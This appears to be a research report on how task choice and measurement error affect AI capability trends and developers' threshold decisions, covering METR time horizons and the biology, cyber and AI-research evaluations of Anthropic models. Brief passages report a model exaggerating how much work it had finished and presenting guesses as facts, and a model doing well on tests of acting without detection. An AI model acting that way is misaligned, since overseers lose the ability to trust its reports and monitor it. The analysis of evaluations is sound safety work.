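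For a threshold, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. Correcting for noise in METR's human completion times and moving from benchmarks to real work would both lower the measured level, so a developer that relies on METR's scale is more likely to apply safeguards too early than too late. Counting cheating as failure, or leaving out the kind of work a model is best at, would make the measured level too low and late safeguards more likely.

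### Cyber and biology suites

Scores in the fields that worry developers most also depend on the choice of tasks, though the evidence is less detailed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12 percent on its suite, which covers cybersecurity, biology and nine other fields. The 12 percent is an average over all 11 fields, so it doesn't give a level for cybersecurity, but the contrast shows how much a suite's designers can make the same generation of models look strong or weak.

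Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. A team that wanted to test for dangerous abilities would choose different fields. Even within cybersecurity, tasks that a company would pay for might have little to do with attacks on power stations.

The bootstrap also can't measure the uncertainty in a perfect score. A model that passes every task will pass every task in each of the 10,000 artificial suites, so the interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent. Yet a model that passes 60 out of 60 randomly chosen tasks could still fail up to about 5 percent of the tasks in the wider population. We also can't tell from a perfect score how much harder the tasks could be before the model began to fail. On a benchmark of easy targets, a model could score 100 percent long before it reached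 OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

In biology, a trial that compares novices working with and without the model can include hundreds of people and still test only one task, if everyone attempts the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. Recruiting more novices would give a more precise estimate of how much the model helps with that task, but would not show whether it helps as much with others. The trial's confidence interval does not account for the possibility that the model is very useful for one laboratory technique and almost useless for the next.

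## When trends depend on the tasks too

If much of the error in time horizons is shared, changing how METR times its tasks should move the horizons a lot and the doubling time very little. ErnestScribbler tested this in November 2026 by recalculating METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, which is at most about 12 days for a doubling time of four months.

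The horizons changed much more, by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow. Counting the failed human attempts that METR ignores raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Even if the horizon of the first model in a trend rose by 28 percent and that of the last by 47 percent, the ratio between them would change by only 15 percent, or a fifth of a doubling.

More skilled people may have done the harder tasks, which would make the recorded lengths of long tasks too short compared with those of short tasks. This bias might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it and has asked METR for the data to do so. Suppose METR's one-minute tasks are timed correctly, but its eight-hour tasks would take the people who did the short ones 16 hours. Models whose measured horizons grew from one minute to eight hours would then have reached 16 hours,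 which is 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9. If the measured doubling time were seven months, the true doubling time would be 6.3 months.

These calculations all use METR's existing tasks, so they test the effect of timing errors but not of the choice of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, went a little further by leaving out the set of very short tasks, which take people up to about a minute. On the remaining tasks, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11 percent of the rate for 2019–2025 on the full suite. This is reassuring, but removing tasks from a suite is a milder test than writing a new suite.

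### Shifting and stretching the scale

A new suite can multiply every model's horizon by the same factor, which leaves the doubling time alone. It can also spread the models further apart or push them closer together, like the cloth tape that changed the measured difference between Anna and Ben. A straight line can describe both effects:

new log horizon = shift + stretch × old log horizon

The shift does not change the trend's slope, but the stretch multiplies it, so the new doubling time is the old one divided by the stretch.

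Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted this line to seven models that METR had tested on both its original suite and Time Horizon 1.1. The stretch was 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling time of seven months on the original suite would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval.

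Changing the task suite, for example, cut the time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from about 9 minutes to 4 but raised that of Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, so the gap between them grew from five doublings to 6.3.

The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its task suite. Dividing 165 by Costa's stretch gives 137, so the stretch accounts for most of the fall. In both results, METR's new tasks alone made AI progress look about a quarter faster, but the results don't confirm each other because they come from largely the same measurements.

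Seven models are too few to estimate the stretch precisely. Leaving out any one of them gives a figure between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result does not depend on a single model. But Costa calculates that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only a stretch of about 25 percent or more, and that detecting 10 percent would take about 31 models. The method also treats the old horizons as exact. Random error in them would normally make the estimated stretch too small, but the two suites share many tasks, and errors common to both raise the estimate.

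Whether a new test stretches the scale can even depend on the units. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, the stretch was 1.312, so the models seemed further apart on the new test. In log odds, it was 0.976, almost a pure shift. An analyst could use the same twelve scores to argue that progress looks 31 percent faster on the new test or about the same on both.

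When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they found a shorter doubling time than on their own tasks, apparently because the scale was stretched. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low, particularly for the easier problems. That would make early models look weaker than they were and the trend too steep.

### Equal ratios, unequal gains

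Equal steps on a scale can also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used models' results to estimate how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes a person. Over most of the range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises, so a model needs little extra ability to move from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one.

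Suppose that task difficulty normally rises by one unit per doubling of task length, but by only a fifth of a unit per doubling between two and 30 minutes, and that models gain one unit of ability every four months. The horizon would grow from two minutes to 30 in about three months, but the next fifteenfold increase, to seven and a half hours, would take about 16 months. Anyone who looked only at the horizons would see a burst of progress and then a slowdown, although ability had risen steadily.

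METR's chart shows no such burst because METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, rescaled to fit METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's. The two suggest that METR may be unintentionally measuring general ability on the suite more than the length of task a model can do. The trend therefore seems to reflect a real, steady gain in ability, but the levels in minutes are unreliable for models with horizons of roughly two to 15 minutes.

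The best models passed that range long ago, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should hold for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, horizons will jump there without much gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons will seem to stall.

The conversion from scores to hours also affects how fast progress looks. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that OpenAI's o3 scored about 66 percent on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70 percent and Opus 4.5 about 75 percent. On the time-horizon scale, Opus 4.5 appears about twice as capable as GPT-5 and nearly three times as capable as o3. A METR researcher explained in the same discussion that the trend is exponential mainly because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at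 a fairly steady rate. The researcher replaced METR's logistic curve with a cruder one and still got an exponential, so the trend does not depend on that curve. But the same results can be described as either a doubling or a gain of a few points every few months.

Changing the definition of a horizon can alter the measured growth rate even more than changing the task suite. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a horizon as the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. Horizons doubled every 1.9 months under that definition, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period.

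The difference is mostly geometry. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so the human success curve and the model's curve slope the same way. When two lines are nearly parallel, raising one slightly moves the point where they cross a long way. If both curves are logistic, with slopes β<sub>human</sub> and β<sub>model</sub>, and models improve without changing their slope, the crossing point moves faster than the 50 percent horizon by a factor of

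β<sub>model</sub>/(β<sub>model</sub> − β<sub>human</sub>)

If the human curve were 72 percent as steep as the model's, that alone would explain the difference between doubling times of 6.8 months and 1.9 months. Both rates can be correct, so a policy that refers to a doubling time has to specify which horizon is doubling.

### Errors that affect only the newest models

Errors that affect old and new models alike cancel out of the trend, but saturation mostly affects the newest models, so it can tilt the trend. For example, the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly too fast. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less.

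Noise in the human times has the same effect on a larger scale. Barry's rough correction for it lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent, or 0.64 doublings, but noise made little difference to models older than Opus 4.5. The shorter the period a trend covers, the more this correction raises its doubling time. If the doubling time measured from the first model to the last is seven months over six years, lowering the last model's horizon by 0.64 doublings raises it to about 7.5 months. If it is four months over one year, the same correction raises it to 5.1 months.

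The 80 percent horizon is a partial check because it falls at shorter task lengths, where the suite has many more tasks. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 50 and 80 percent horizons had moved together for years. With Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon jumped ahead while the 80 percent horizon stayed roughly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. One commenter took this as evidence that measurement noise had inflated the 50 percent figure.

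They may be right, but METR calculates both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so the two are not independent measurements. If a model improves on very long tasks, the fitted curve can become shallower, which lowers the 80 percent horizon even if the model is as reliable as before on short ones.

### Training for tasks that tests can score

Tasks that a program can check are the easiest to train models on and the easiest to put in a suite. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Many of the tasks around that length were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which OpenAI had openly trained its coding models to do. The post does not accuse anyone of training for METR's chart. A developer could lengthen its models' horizons unintentionally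 by working on the same skills for commercial reasons.

This would not affect the trend if it inflated every model's horizon equally. But developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, so recent models have probably gained more from it than older ones. Suppose that ability in ordinary work doubles every six months, and that better training on testable tasks adds one extra doubling a year on the suite. Measured horizons would then double every four months.

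In a 2025 comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, someone who used models on METR's own code wrote that the models' ability at well-defined tasks was improving faster than their usefulness on that code. The November 2026 tests in which models did badly at judging and designing research fit that account but can't confirm it, because they show that judgment is at a lower level, not how fast it is improving. Only repeated tests could show whether it is also improving more slowly.

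Other suites give similar rates for technical work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8, from ten successive leading models on a separate benchmark. This differs from METR's doubling time by only weeks, but the horizons themselves are three to six times as long. GPT-4's horizon is about 24 minutes and Opus 4.6's is 37.7 hours, compared with about 4 minutes and 12 hours in METR's results.

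METR's comparison of fields offers looser support. In software, science questions and math contests, horizons were doubling every two to six months in mid-2025, which works out to between fourfold and 64-fold growth in a year.

A critic of METR's chart, replying to readers on the news site Transformer, denies that these other benchmarks confirm the trend. The critic argues that many of their human times are guesses by the people who labeled the tasks, that the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and that developers train hard for all of them. The first objection also applies to WeirdML, because an AI model estimated its human times. Counting charts also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample of the public record came from METR's time-horizon project.

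The critic is right that agreement between suites can't rule out an error they share. But it is still good evidence that models have been improving quickly at testable technical tasks, since the suites use different problems and time estimates. It is much weaker evidence of how fast models are improving at the rest of a researcher's job.

### Exponential, faster or slowing

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. If progress is accelerating, the doubling time shrinks, and forecasts based on the average rate will give dates that are too late. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results available in February 2026. All four fit about equally well, but they give very different forecasts. The table shows when the 50 percent horizon would reach each length, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

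| Growth in time horizons | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Steadily accelerating | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, which can bend either way | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
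| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss chose 125 years because some forecasters use it as the point at which AI could fully automate coding. The projected date for reaching that point shifts by two and a half years depending on whether growth is assumed to be constant or accelerating. The intervals, like the one for Moss's doubling time, are probably too narrow.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the older models badly. He guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best. Moss then added the older data and still could not tell which of the four curves fit best. The longer record has a visible bend that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss had wanted to try two straight lines that meet around the release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, which would mean that progress sped up once and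 then held a new steady rate.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that growth in AI capabilities is slowing. It fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and finds that their growth in hours peaked on June 6, 2025. It attributes the recent gains to a temporary boost from reasoning, which developers added to models whose underlying abilities had stopped improving.

Measured horizons have already passed the ceiling this forecast implies. An S-curve grows fastest at half its final height. GPT-5 came out two months after the forecast's date of fastest growth and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes near it levels off at no more than about four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following February, and the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours. The method was fragile because it minimized squared errors in hours. Missing a recent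 model's horizon by an hour counted as much as missing 3,600 older models' horizons by a minute each, so a few new models largely determined where the curve bent. Growth could still level off later, and the data through early 2026 don't rule that out.

### Average rate, recent rate and acceleration

People commonly describe the trend by its average rate over several years, its recent rate, and whether it is accelerating. The table shows how three errors would affect each of these, assuming that horizons doubled every seven months over six years but every four months in the last year. The rates are calculated from the first and last model in each period.

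| Error | Six-year doubling time | Last year's doubling time | Last year's speed compared with six-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 4 months | 1.75 times |
| Every horizon is twice too long | 7 months | 4 months | 1.75 times |
| Suite stretches the scale by 1.206 throughout | 5.8 months | 3.3 months | 1.75 times |
| Newest model needs a 36 percent cut | 7.5 months | 5.1 months | 1.5 times |

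The average rate over several years is the most reliable of the three. Changing the human completion times, the shortest tasks or the task suite shifts it by up to about a fifth. However, it describes only the kind of work in the suite.

The recent rate is less certain, though most estimates of the doubling time for software tasks fall between three and a half and five months. A forecast for 2026 based on the recent rate was also more accurate than one based on the long-run rate. In January, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025, a four-month doubling time gives 40 hours a year later, which matches the week of work METR reported that month. The match is partly luck, because METR had changed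 the task suite in between, and a different set of long tasks could easily have given half or twice the figure.

Acceleration is the hardest to establish, because it depends on the difference between two rates, one of which is estimated from the newest models. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The size of the measured acceleration depends heavily on the task suite. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the trend since 2021 was similar on both of METR's suites. If the long-run doubling time was about 210 days on each, progress since 2023 exceeded the long-run rate by 27 percent on the old suite and 60 percent on the new one. Stretching the whole scale evenly would have left this comparison unchanged, so the new suite must have stretched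 some parts of the scale more than others.

The direction of the change is better supported than its size. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human completion times, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The same post put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months and predicted that it would lengthen in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning became more expensive to scale up. METR's November estimate of about 3.6 months shows neither that slowdown nor further acceleration, although it comes from a different task suite. Task results alone therefore support a faster pace since about 2024, but they don't show that the pace is still increasing.

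## How developers decide that a threshold has been crossed

A developer's staff decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so an error in a test score matters only as far as they rely on the score. Anthropic now relies on its scores less than its published cut-offs might suggest. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 reached a level that Anthropic considers notable on four of the company's five automated biology tests, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons.

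Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with the model, explains that decision and two others, about cyberattacks and AI research. Only vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, while the public gets the same model with extra safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5.1.

### Ruling out an ability

Easy tests are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. How much a pass reveals depends on how many harmless models pass too:

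odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | able)/P(pass | not able)

Suppose Heron's evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of one to four, that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon. They give it a written biology test that 95 percent of models with that ability would pass, but only 10 percent of models without it. A pass multiplies the odds by 9.5 and raises the probability to 70 percent. A failure lowers the probability to about 1 percent, which might be low enough to release Heron without further study.

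Two years later, models generally know far more biology, and 90 percent of those without the dangerous ability also pass. Because the test is saturated, a pass now raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20 percent to only 21.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the upper tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaigns targeted simulated people.

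Writing harder tasks postpones the problem of models exceeding what the tests can measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not find the limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the general trend, mistakes it had seen the model make in open-ended work, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

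### Precaution in 2025

A developer that can't rule out an ability can look for better evidence or apply the safeguards anyway. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 required stricter security and stronger filters for models that could help novices make weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes a trial with human participants, probing by experts, and seven sets of biology questions and tasks. After these tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it released the model with those safeguards.

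Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Precaution makes the decision less sensitive to measurement error. If a company will apply the same safeguards whether a model scores 70 or 90 percent, the decision doesn't depend on which score is right. Some of the burden falls on legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges, for instance, that the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests.

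Precaution is also hard to reverse. In September 2026 Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it because the model was generally more capable than earlier models it already treated that way. By then it was using only three of the seven sets from 2025 to assess known weapons, and it planned to drop one of those.

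### Biology

The table shows the five automated tests. The first three concern known weapons and the last two concern new ones.

| Test | Cut-off for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade the checks of gene-synthesis companies, for 10 pathogens | All five criteria met for all 10 | Met for 1 of 10 |
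| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people; a higher cut-off is the best of the 57 | Above the lower cut-off |
| Predicting which of 1,000 modified virus shells will assemble | Basic use of an existing protein model | Above the cut-off |

Two virology tasks are far too few to show how a model would do on such tasks in general. If they were a random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the average score would run from 0.46 to beyond the maximum of 1. The score of 0.81 is just above the cut-off and could easily have fallen below it if one task had been slightly different.

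Two models can rank differently on the same questions when the testing software changes. Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 with the old software (0.59 to 0.56), but lower with the new software (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for the threshold, and it is probably right, since both models scored more than twice the experts' average with either version.

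The RNA test has the best human comparison. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each limited to two hours of tool use. On average it predicted the behavior of unseen sequences better than 90 percent of the people, and one attempt beat all of them. But the test is a single problem, and Anthropic describes it as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for designing new sequences.

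Anthropic gave more weight to people who worked with the model. Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third chemist gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

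In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with a specialist in using AI models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

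Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for new weapons, which is about replacing scarce specialists. That exercise could suggest that the model was close to the threshold, and Anthropic agreed that generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario. But the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and made overconfident estimates and unworkable plans. The experts had noticed these weaknesses in an earlier version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat weaker in these respects than the final one, which would mean that the test understated the final model's abilities.

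The decision had already become harder by June, when Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It put both models below the threshold but restricted their use in biology research more tightly than it had for weaker models such as Opus 5. So even a definite verdict did not determine all of the safeguards.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for Californian and European law, defines two cyber tiers without using a score. A Tier 1 model can give useful technical help with attacks that use known methods, but large operations still need people. A Tier 2 model can run operations entirely by itself, develop new ways to attack, and adapt to keep its access to a system.

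Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 because the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability", but noted that the model was getting closer to Tier 2. Mythos 5.1 was at least as good as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests, and much better than Opus 5 on nearly all of the tests Anthropic reported.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, shows how little a score can contribute to that judgment. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has five tries at building an attack. A program checks which of 16 steps the model completes, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code. The measurement is careful, and the graded steps reveal more than a pass or fail would. But all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, and the patch points the model to each one, so the test doesn't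 involve finding unknown flaws.

As in biology, Anthropic added cyber safeguards even though the model had not crossed a threshold. When Fable 5.1's cyber filters flag a request, it goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters because the new model was more capable.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. The restriction was Anthropic's best-known precaution of the year, but no formal capability threshold seems to have required it. Mythos Preview was presumably in Tier 1, since Anthropic put the stronger Mythos 5.1 there five months later. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it wrote that models of this class "have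 reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but it was using "threshold" to describe its own concern.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's case was therefore better supported on how the model compared with the trend than on how dangerous it was in absolute terms, which remained a matter of judgment.

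### AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is crossed if models could replace its research staff or if the rate of progress doubles. The most important evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace staff came from ordinary use. Staff had worked with the model extensively before its release and found that it often presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished, and ignored key instructions. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

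Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It used CoBench, which recreates the company's code, logs and internal messages as they were on a past date. The model has to diagnose a problem that an Anthropic engineer later solved, and another AI model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

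This is how developers should rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, because the tasks come from the real job, the test gives a numerical score, and the model can still fail. But staff judgment also affects how Anthropic interprets the results. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the test might have understated Mythos 5.1's ability, perhaps because the model tends to run shorter investigations.

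Anthropic measures the rate of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95 percent interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Opus 5 scored 160.7, both inside that interval.

The interval is probably too narrow. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. Any two of these selections overlap heavily, so their results differ less than results from separate suites would. For a simple average over *n* benchmarks, the variance between selections is

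σ²/(0.8*n*) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 × σ²/*n*

which is a quarter of the true sampling variance, σ²/*n*. The typical error is then twice what the method shows. The index isn't a simple average, so the factor of two is only approximate, but a full bootstrap of the kind METR uses would probably give a much wider interval.

METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and one source it could not disclose. It also had ten working days to run its own tests. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Anthropic's public models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it was below expert level at writing an open-ended research report and judging conceptual arguments. METR repeated its June conclusion about projects lasting several weeks. It added that it was collecting evidence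 about the model's abilities, not checking whether Anthropic had applied its own threshold correctly.

### Reviews by METR

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed all of the company's models as of July 15. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

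METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. No method discussed so far could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A few days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

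Outsiders can't easily judge who read the evidence better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

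METR's October review covered a different part of the risk report, on whether Anthropic's models might do catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

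They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited capability depends on a reliable measure of capability, and it weakens with each new model. By September, Mythos 5.1 had done better than any earlier Claude model on some tests of acting without detection.

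Anthropic had just raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. As with the tighter biology restrictions, no test score required the change.

### Does the choice of tasks still matter?

Task-sampling error might seem harmless if no score triggers anything automatically, and the Mythos 5.1 decisions partly support this view. If Anthropic had used five other automated biology tests, it would almost certainly have kept its safeguards for known weapons. It would probably also have reached the same verdict on new weapons, because it based that verdict on the experts' experience. Better statistics for the two virology tasks would not have changed either decision.

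People who judge a model from experience are also sampling tasks. The experts tried a limited number of scenarios, and the crop-disease exercise had only one. Anthropic's researchers saw how Mythos 5.1 handled the work they chose to give it. The model would look more capable than it is if they kept the hardest problems for themselves, and less capable if they gave it little of the work that suits it best. Researchers can't estimate the size of this error by resampling their impressions.

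Judgment adds further errors. The three chemists gave ratings that spanned most of the scale they shared. Anthropic and METR disagreed about how to describe an estimate just below two, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer. The thresholds can also change. The August report lists revised versions of those for AI research and new weapons.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She points out that companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could verify or disprove. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks and found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

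The objection therefore holds for individual test scores but not for the decision as a whole. Heron's confidence interval at least shows a committee how uncertain the measurement is. The statement that a model "does not seem close" to replacing researchers could be better founded than any score, but it gives no indication of how often such statements are wrong.

Developers could measure part of that error by having several independent panels judge the same evidence without seeing each other's conclusions. Disagreement between the panels would give only a minimum for the uncertainty, because they could all share the same mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, in which outside auditors choose their own measures and have secure access to confidential evidence. The auditors would state how much confidence each audit can support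 on a four-level scale, and its findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. In biology, Anthropic could apply filters it had already built, so it did not need to know exactly how capable Mythos 5.1 was. Delaying the next model is a much greater burden, so a company facing a delay has more reason to insist on evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

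Developers can make some of these decisions by comparing models, without estimating an absolute capability level. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) begins its risk assessment by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

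## Thresholds based on comparison with another model

Anthropic could judge Opus 5 by comparison because it had already decided what safeguards Fable 5 needed. Turning such a comparison into a general rule requires naming a reference model, giving both models the same tasks, and setting the smallest gain that triggers the rule. For example, a rule might require a full risk assessment of any model whose time horizon is at least 50 percent longer than Heron's. The rule can be applied without knowing either model's true horizon, and the ratio of the two horizons is more certain than either horizon if the models share more than half of their error.

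Suppose Heron's successor, Osprey, has a measured horizon of 36 hours, 20 percent longer than Heron's 30. If the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1.55, Osprey's true horizon could be from 23 percent shorter than Heron's to 86 percent longer. Osprey needs no assessment under a rule that covers only models shown to be at least 50 percent better, but it does need one under a rule that exempts only models shown to be less than 50 percent better. Both rules set the limit at 50 percent, so a regulator who writes "clearly more capable" should also say who has to prove what.

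### Comparisons in company policies and European law

Early safety frameworks compared models mainly by effective compute, the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase, and OpenAI's at every doubling. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, it doubles in under four months, quadruples in under eight and grows sixfold in about ten.

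The EU's Code of Practice compares the models themselves and puts the burden of proof on the developer. For a given risk, a developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators if its model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risk is unacceptable. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark by more than a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would make it more dangerous.

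The result depends heavily on that margin. If two models are equally capable and their results on ten benchmarks vary independently, then without a margin the new one will score no higher than the other on any of the ten in only about one in a thousand comparisons. With a margin of two typical errors on each benchmark, it would pass about four times in five, but a model that is really better on every benchmark by half a typical error would also pass half the time.

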